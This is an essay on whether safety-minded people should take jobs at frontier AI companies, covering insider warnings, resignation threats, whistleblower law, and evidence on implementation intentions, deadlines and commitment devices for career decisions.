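An employee can also give a warning without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in response to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more worried they are. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that it was unusual for current staff to support a departing critic so openly.

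The graduate can reveal a hidden danger only if she knows about it, and a new recruit may not. One critic of such jobs expects companies to limit the most sensitive information to senior staff as the stakes rise. The critic also thinks an insider can blow the whistle only once, because a company that can't fire her can still move her away from sensitive work. That gives her a reason to wait for better evidence. If the danger grows gradually, she may never see a clearly right moment to speak, and may wait until a warning is too late to help.

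Some warnings don't require secrets. Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers say in private. People listened because he had worked at both companies and, as he told Mills, no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's success. Inside a company, though, holding shares may make an employee more persuasive when she argues for a costly delay, because she would lose money along with her colleagues.

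People can keep the standing to give such a warning after they leave the job. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them support a legal challenge to the company's plan to end control by its non-profit parent. In May, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control. The company had been talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had far more power over the outcome, so the former employees' contribution was probably modest. But they also gave up little to make it, since they had already left.

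California's SB 53 makes some warnings less risky for current employees. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain reports by staff who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger isn't illegal. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company has to prove, to a high standard, that it would have treated her the same way without the report.

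The law would probably not have covered Coxon for most of his time at Anthropic, because he was training models, and its new protections do not extend to posts on X or interviews with journalists. No law can make colleagues trust someone who has reported them. If the graduate wants the law's protection, she has a reason to prefer a job that involves assessing risks.

An employee's option to warn may also become less valuable. Amodei has proposed a law that would give independent assessors the same access as employees, so that they can check a company's safety measures from inside. If that becomes normal, people whose job is to raise the alarm will see much of what an employee sees.

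### Taking skills and savings elsewhere

The graduate is most likely to use the option to leave with her skills and savings, because it doesn't depend on a crisis. *Reasons for and against* lists what she could take with her: engineering skills, a prestigious name, savings, and an easier time raising money for a new organisation. Benton used this option when he went to METR. Coxon told AFP that he planned to work for a non-profit.

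As with any option, only the opportunities that the job adds should count. The critic who doubted that new staff would learn secrets also argues that anyone a frontier company would hire as a researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere. The job can also remove options. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may be wary of someone with a financial stake in a company they oversee. If AI causes a disaster, having worked for the company responsible may become embarrassing.

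An employee who leaves usually forfeits any shares that have not yet vested. Because shares tend to vest in stages, employees often have a good reason to stay a few more months, and then a few more. Anthropic's flotation should make leaving somewhat easier for its staff, since those who can sell their vested shares no longer need to keep their money tied to the company's prospects, though they may still find that the amount they need has grown.

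Using the option to leave does not guarantee a good result. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and used their skills to start another frontier AI company. People who worry about AI still disagree about whether that made the world safer.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

An option to leave can be valuable even if its holder never uses it. Suppose a safety test would cost the company 3 units, and losing the graduate would cost it 10. If her managers think there is more than a 30% chance that she will leave unless they run the test, they do better by running it. She then stays, and anyone counting resignations would say her option went unused. But if her managers have seen several of her colleagues threaten to leave and then stay, they may put the chance at 10% and refuse to run the test.

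An employee can have influence because she might leave, even if she isn't certain to, but not if everyone knows she never would. Her managers can judge how likely she is to leave from her circumstances. A large mortgage or shares that vest soon would make it seem less likely, and a job offer from elsewhere would make it seem more likely.

Managers also have to know what would make her stay. In the forum discussion about quitting, a former OpenAI employee wished that the company had better security but had not left for that reason. If security had been the reason, the employee would have found out what measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections before leaving. Someone who resigns over a general loss of trust may be right to do so, but gives the company nothing to fix.

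The threat to quit works best for measures that do the company little harm. If losing one researcher does 10 units of harm, losing ten might do about 100. If delaying a flagship model would do 500, the company will let all ten leave rather than delay it. The ten people Shlegeris imagined could therefore win many small improvements and still be unable to stop a launch.

Employees can win a larger concession when more of them threaten to leave. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless he returned, which he did within days. They risked little by signing, because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and many owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. Staff who threaten to leave over safety are usually fewer, and they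 lose money if they leave.

Acting together also makes it safer to speak. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. Amodei signed it, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, and Anthropic endorsed it. An Anthropic employee therefore risked very little by signing, and her signature is weak evidence that she would make a sacrifice. But the letter may have helped Coxon, because he was harder to dismiss as a crank after more than a thousand insiders had expressed a similar worry.

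### What the job costs in the meantime

Working at a frontier company can do harm even if the graduate never uses any of her options. Most directly, she may speed up AI development and leave everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks this is a main effect of the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including sales and fundraising. Safety research can also speed up development, as reinforcement learning from human feedback arguably did, but 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall.

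People sometimes reply that somebody else would do the work anyway. 80,000 Hours does not find this convincing, since a company that makes someone an offer presumably expects her to do the job better than the next candidate. The reply also weakens the case for taking the job, because a replacement who would speed up development just as much might also do safety research just as well. It works better for someone with ordinary skills but unusual concern about safety, because her replacement would do the same work but be less likely to object at a critical moment.

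Working at an AI company can also discourage people from speaking out. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that staff who say inflammatory things on a podcast would probably lose permission to speak to the media, and might lose their jobs if they carried on after a warning. The researcher thought this was normal for a large company and worth accepting. Elmore thinks most of the harm comes from this silence, because people who work for AI companies, or hope to, stop telling the public how dangerous AI is. Some employees can speak very bluntly, as Hubinger and Marks have, but both are senior, and Anthropic's chief executive has said similar things himself.

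Safetywashing means presenting work or an organisation as reducing AI risk when it does little to reduce it. An employee can contribute to it without saying anything, because her presence suggests that careful people are in charge. One participant in the discussion with the DeepMind researcher argued that companies use alignment research as a main excuse for dangerous work, and that politicians would be alarmed if all the alignment researchers resigned together. The DeepMind researcher doubted this, because much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions could pass for alignment research, and most people doing it would stay.

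A good reputation for safety also helps a company hire. Coxon has said he moved to Anthropic because it seemed to take safety more seriously than its rivals, and he continued training models there. Safety researchers who never worked on those models may have helped recruit him by contributing to that reputation. Drawing talent away from a less careful company could be a benefit if the reputation is deserved, but it is a drawback if the company would behave much the same without the safety researchers.

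These costs recur every year, but the critical moment may never come. Suppose the graduate would do 5 units of good a year at the non-profit. On a company's safety team, better models and colleagues would raise the value of her research to 6 units a year, but she would do 1 unit of harm by speeding up development and another through silence and safetywashing. Her holding cost is then 1 unit a year, or 4 over four years. Suppose also that she has a 50% chance of being in a position to sway a critical decision in that time, and that swaying it would gain 20 units. To break even, she would need to be at least 40% likely to use her influence once in that position. If the likelihood were Elmore's one in ten, the gain would have to be 80 units.

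The result depends more on her role at the company than on her resolve to act. If her research there were worth 8 units a year, she should take the job even if she would never use the option. If she were training more capable models instead, she would lose the 5 units from the non-profit and might do 3 units of harm a year, for a total loss of 32 units. Even if she were certain to act at the critical moment, the option would be worth only 10 units.

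### Advice for and against

80,000 Hours revised its article on these jobs in 2024, after becoming more worried about the companies. It says that such a job is the best choice for some readers but would be extremely harmful for others, depending on the role, the company and the person. It recommends avoiding work whose main effect is to speed up AI progress. It also says that the hope of changing a company's culture should not be a big reason to join, which rules out the simplest argument for taking a job there to gain influence later.

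On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd was more open to insiders who disagree with their employer, but only if they are very unusual people. He finds it frightening to think that nobody at the leading companies might be worried about safety, and would ideally like each to have a few people who are. He also pointed out that it is convenient to conclude that the most useful job in the world is at a famous company that pays extremely well. He said people who reach that conclusion should question their motives and have a concrete plan that they couldn't carry out as well elsewhere.

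Elmore advises people in these jobs to quit, writing, "You will be corrupted." She thought it reasonable in 2016, when OpenAI was small, to place safety-minded people there, but believes that ChatGPT's success ended any chance of influencing such companies from inside. The departures of 2024 support part of her argument, since experienced people had pressed OpenAI to put safety first and given up. But they had not been corrupted, since they left because of their concerns, and several later criticised the company in public. Elmore may have in mind the people who stayed, whom outsiders know least about.

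Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has explained in detail why he took such a job. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. He joined because he thought the work was important and that he was well suited to it, and because he wanted to see up close how companies develop AI.

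Option value was therefore not Carlsmith's main reason for taking the job. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but said he was wary of any argument that relied on it making a sacrifice that would cripple its business. He negotiated some of his freedom in advance. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write what he likes on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He regards losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to leave.

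Commenters pressed Carlsmith about the shares. One thought that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it is judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for now. His reasons included security, his family, "option value in an uncertain world" and the possibility of donating part of the money. He intends to reconsider as he learns more, and hopes he will admit it and leave if joining the company turns out to be a mistake. By then he may have more money at stake and closer ties to his colleagues.

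## How to make a career option more likely to be used

People who hope, as Carlsmith does, that they would leave a job that turned out to be a mistake can prepare with a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes them more likely to do what they plan. On The Cognitive Revolution, Todd recommended a written promise of the form "If this type of thing happens, I will do this", made to close friends who are willing to object. The graduate could also set a date for deciding, save enough to cover a move, and try the other path on a small scale before she needs it.

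### What a higher chance of use is worth

In the career formula's first example, raising the graduate's chance of using the option from 20% to 50% adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 10, or 0.9 units of impact, which turns a loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.5. If she is going to take the software job anyway, she should give up at most 0.9 units for this increase. If she can still choose the non-profit, the limit is 0.5, because she could avoid the 0.4 loss by turning the software job down.

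Each percentage point added to her chance of using the option is worth 0.03 units, about what she gives up in eight weeks at the software company if her holding cost of 1 is spread evenly over five years. So an evening spent writing down a plan is worthwhile even if it raises her chance only slightly. The plan is much less certain to raise her chance to one third, the level at which the software job breaks even.

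### Written triggers

Psychologists call Todd's kind of promise an implementation intention, which is a plan to take a specific action in a specific situation. An example is "If a committee that works on AI advertises a junior post, I will apply within two weeks." "I will move into policy when the time is right" doesn't qualify, because it specifies neither the situation nor the action.

Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of plans that specify when, where and how to act on a goal in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, people who made such a plan did better than people who didn't by 0.65 standard deviations (*d* = 0.65), which puts the average planner ahead of about 74% of non-planners. A later review of 642 tests found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. The effects were larger when people wrote the plan in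 if-then form, cared a lot about the goal and rehearsed the plan.

Strengthening a person's intention to act seems to achieve less. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed the strength of people's intentions. A change of 0.66 standard deviations in intentions led to a change of only 0.36 in behavior.

If we assume that people's readiness to move follows a bell curve, we can convert these effects into rough chances that an option will be used. An effect of 0.65 would raise the graduate's chance of using the option from 20% to about 42%, and the software job would be worth +0.27. An effect of 0.27 would raise the chance to only 28%, and the job would still be worth −0.15. Many of the experiments concern things people can do within days or weeks, such as exercising, so the lower effect is probably the better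 guide to a career change five years away.

The closest evidence on careers comes from a trial with 1,097 unemployed South Africans aged 18 to 35. *Bridging the Intention-Behavior Gap* (Abel, Burger and colleagues, 2017) compared people who only attended a job-search workshop with people who were also asked to fill in a weekly plan of how, when and where they would look for work. The planners sent about 15% more applications, although they spent no more time searching. They also received 30% more job offers, and employment rose by 26%. Because people may exaggerate their efforts to researchers, the team also texted all participants about a real vacancy, using a number they could not connect with the study. Planners were 11% more likely to apply than people who had only attended the workshop.

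If a plan made the graduate 26% more likely to use the option, her chance would rise from 20% to only about 25%. Unlike these job seekers, she also has a comfortable job to leave. They already wanted to apply for more jobs than they did, and they could start the following week.

Some planning exercises have little or no effect. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Carrera, Royer and colleagues asked gym members to choose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks. The experiment had 877 participants, enough to rule out all but a very small effect, even though most of them believed that planning helped. Katherine Milkman and colleagues found in 2011 that a planning prompt increased flu vaccinations at workplaces that offered them on a single day, but not at those that offered several days. This suggests that a plan for a career move is more likely to help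 if it names a particular event than if the move could happen in any month.

### Dates for deciding

For more than 20 years, the best-known evidence that deadlines help people came from Ariely and Wertenbroch's 2002 paper. In one of its studies, 60 students had three weeks to proofread three documents. The paper reported that students with a deadline each week made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with one deadline at the end. Data Colada's *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) puts this effect at *d* = 2.5, which is larger than the difference in height between men and women. In the group with one deadline, 18 of the 20 students matched another student's score exactly on all three documents.

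Wertenbroch, who says he never had the data, accepted that much or all of it was false and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Ariely now also says the data can't be trusted, but that he isn't sure how this happened. The paper therefore no longer counts as evidence about deadlines.

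Better evidence suggests that people want deadlines more than they benefit from them. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, around 90% of the people who could set their own deadlines did so, but the deadlines did not help them. An earlier experiment by Nicholas Burger and colleagues offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to meet weekly targets. Bisin and Hyndman attributed the failures in their own experiment to people starting close to the deadline and finding the task harder than they expected.

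Short deadlines helped students use their cake vouchers, but the students couldn't extend those deadlines, and claiming a slice of cake takes little work. The graduate can extend any deadline she sets herself, and changing jobs takes months. If she promises to have moved by a certain date, she may well start late and miss it.

Setting a date for deciding takes less effort. She could, for example, compare her job with the best alternative on the first Saturday of every October and write down which one she chooses and why. The date should fall well before the employers she has in mind stop taking applications. None of these experiments tested a yearly career review, so the main reason to do one is that it takes so little effort.

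### Friends, savings and an early test

Abel and colleagues asked about half of their planners to name someone who could help them follow through, and texted that person about the planner's goals. These planners said their helpers were very useful, but they followed through no more often than the other planners. Weekly reminders didn't help either, although people who got them were about 40% more likely to remember their goals. So the graduate should not expect a supportive friend or a calendar alert to help much.

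Todd instead wants friends to object. He thinks standards slide gradually and that people come to resemble their colleagues, so someone inside the company may not notice the change. He also warns that most friends won't speak up, because they want to keep the relationship pleasant. The graduate should probably choose someone who works elsewhere, give them a copy of her promise, and ask them to judge whether its conditions have been met. The South African trial didn't test a friend of this kind.

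Someone who has promised to leave her job still needs savings to live on while she looks for another. If she spends $50,000 a year, she needs $25,000 to cover a six-month search. She should write that figure down at the start, because the lawyer in van Teutem's interviews kept raising his target, and she should keep the money out of her employer's shares. She could also commit part of each future pay rise to savings before she gets used to spending it. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow, a savings scheme for employees, on this principle.

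The graduate can start a small test of the other path straight away. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd suggested an introductory course on AI risk, followed by conversations with people at the organisations one might join. She could ask them how to spend three months making herself as strong an applicant as possible, and their answers would give her an outside opinion of her chances. She could then produce a piece of work to show them. One reader of an online discussion about option value pointed out that without such tests, people can preserve their options for years and never try any of them.

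Testing also makes the eventual move smaller. In the earlier procrastination example, the graduate weighed present effort twice as heavily as future effort and lost 1 unit for each year of delay. She put off a move that took 3 units of effort, and would put off any task that took more than 1. But a task that takes half a unit feels like 1 if she does it now and 1.5 if she leaves it for a year, so she does it now. If she could split the move into six such tasks, she would never put it off. Abel and colleagues similarly think their plans worked by breaking a complicated job into specific parts. She can't divide handing in her notice, but savings make it easier.

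### Five questions about an option

Some people who say they are keeping their options open have simply found a respectable reason to stay where they are. These questions help to tell the difference:

1. What exactly is the option? A good answer names a role and at least one employer that might offer it.
2. When does it expire? "As long as AI matters" is not an answer, since the post may close or the person's skills may go out of date much sooner.
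3. What news would lead to using it? If no possible news would, waiting for news has no value.
4. What has the person already done to prepare? Conversations with employers, savings and finished work count, but reading about the subject counts for little.
5. What did the person do at the last such moment?

A person could make up a role, an expiry date and a trigger in an afternoon. Preparation and past behaviour are harder to make up, so they should count for most when estimating how likely someone is to use an option. They can still mislead, because a new graduate may never have had an opportunity to use one, and someone who turned down their last opportunity may have been right to do so.

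Nadia, an invented example, is in the second year of a machine learning PhD. She says the PhD keeps open the option of a job testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, and she can name two organisations that do this work. The larger one expects to fill its research posts by the end of 2028, so she treats that as the option's expiry date. She has written down that she will apply within two weeks if either organisation advertises a post on monitoring AI agents, and that she will ask both about leaving her PhD immediately if an AI agent can reproduce her group's latest paper without help. She spent last summer working at one of them and has saved six months' living costs. In November 2026, when forecasters began to expect automated AI research sooner, she applied for a job there and came second.

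Nadia has a real option. The rejection should raise her estimate of her chance of use, because she acted and the employer refused, but lower her estimate of the chance that the job will be open to her. Having a real option doesn't mean she should stay in the PhD. If her chance of use is 60% and her other inputs match the graduate's, the option is worth 1.8 units before the holding cost. If the PhD loses her 2 units of useful work, that is more than the option is worth, and she should look for a way to leave now.

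Marcus is a software engineer at a payments company who says he will move into AI safety once he has enough experience. He doesn't have a particular job in mind and thinks he can move whenever he likes. When asked what would make him move, he says he would recognise it when it came up. He has read a lot about AI risk but has never asked an employer what it needs, and he recently took on a larger mortgage. Two years ago a former colleague invited him to apply to a safety organisation, but he wanted to wait for his next promotion. He was promoted eight months later and never applied.

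Marcus should estimate his chance of using the option as close to zero and judge his job by what it achieves now, including anything he donates. He may conclude that it is a good job. If he would rather have a real option, he could ask his former colleague this week what the organisation is looking for, then spend his evenings for a month on work it could assess. If he has done neither after three months, he can treat that as a recent answer to the fifth question.

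### Whether commitment destroys flexibility

A person who commits in advance to a course of action seems to give up the flexibility she made sacrifices to keep. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* makes this point about deadlines, which take away the chance to do a task later on better terms. How much flexibility she loses depends on what she commits to.

Suppose the graduate loses 4 units if she moves into government when she should have stayed, and that any commitment raises her chance of following through from 20% to 50%. The table compares four rules using these assumptions and her other inputs, including a holding cost of 1.

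| Rule | Value before holding cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment; she moves in 20% of the cases where she should | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| She promises to move in five years, whatever she has learned | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| She promises to move if a trigger occurs, and it occurs in 80% of the cases where she should move and 10% of those where she shouldn't | 1.14 | +0.14 |
| The same promise with a trigger that is always right | 1.5 | +0.5 |

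If she promises to move on a fixed date, she can't act on anything she learns in the meantime, so she gains 40% less than she would with a perfect trigger. If a wrong move lost her more than 6 units, she would do better with no commitment. An imperfect trigger keeps about three-quarters of the value. To break even, the trigger has to occur in about 71% of the cases where she ought to move.

Someone who sets a yearly date to decide whether to change jobs keeps more flexibility than if she set a date to move, because she can use whatever she has learned by then. But she will miss a job that opens and closes between reviews. If she also sets a trigger, an event she chooses in advance as a prompt to act, she can respond to events she foresaw as they happen, and the yearly review gives her a chance to respond to the others.

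The promised action can also be to reconsider the decision. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2017) found that people who had made an if-then plan to deliberate adjusted their decisions more when new information arrived. *Implementation intentions and disengagement from a failing course of action* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) compared plans to change course with plans to reflect on whether the course was still right. In its first study, both kinds of plan made people more likely to give up a failing course when things had gone badly before the failure.

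Other research on if-then plans is mixed. In one experiment, people with if-then plans backed out of an action more readily when it began to lose them too much money than people who had only a goal. But people who habitually make such plans find it harder to abandon a goal they have come to doubt. The graduate might therefore plan to reflect on an event if she is unsure now what it would mean, and plan to act on it if she is sure now but expects to lose her nerve.

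A trigger for leaving a job can be badly chosen. Someone who plans to leave "when AI can do my job" may leave too late to be useful anywhere else. If she instead plans to leave "if the company becomes reckless", she may never decide that it has, because she can adjust her idea of recklessness a little each year. Todd advises judging a company by its specific decisions and by whether its leaders kept their commitments, and triggers based on these are harder to explain away. For example, an employee of a frontier AI company might promise to resign if it releases a model without completing a safety test that it had publicly promised to run.

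Even a precise trigger can turn out to be wrong, perhaps because the company replaced a poor test with a better one. She needs to be able to change the promise, but not on the day it would require her to act. She could allow herself to revise it only at the October review, with a written reason that her friend has read. This gives up a little flexibility, since she may occasionally have to act on a trigger she would have dropped a few months later.

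Writing down the triggers also lets her review her decision later. If the option expires and none of the events on her list has happened, she has some evidence that she was right not to use it. If two of them happened and she stayed, she should think herself less likely to use her next option.
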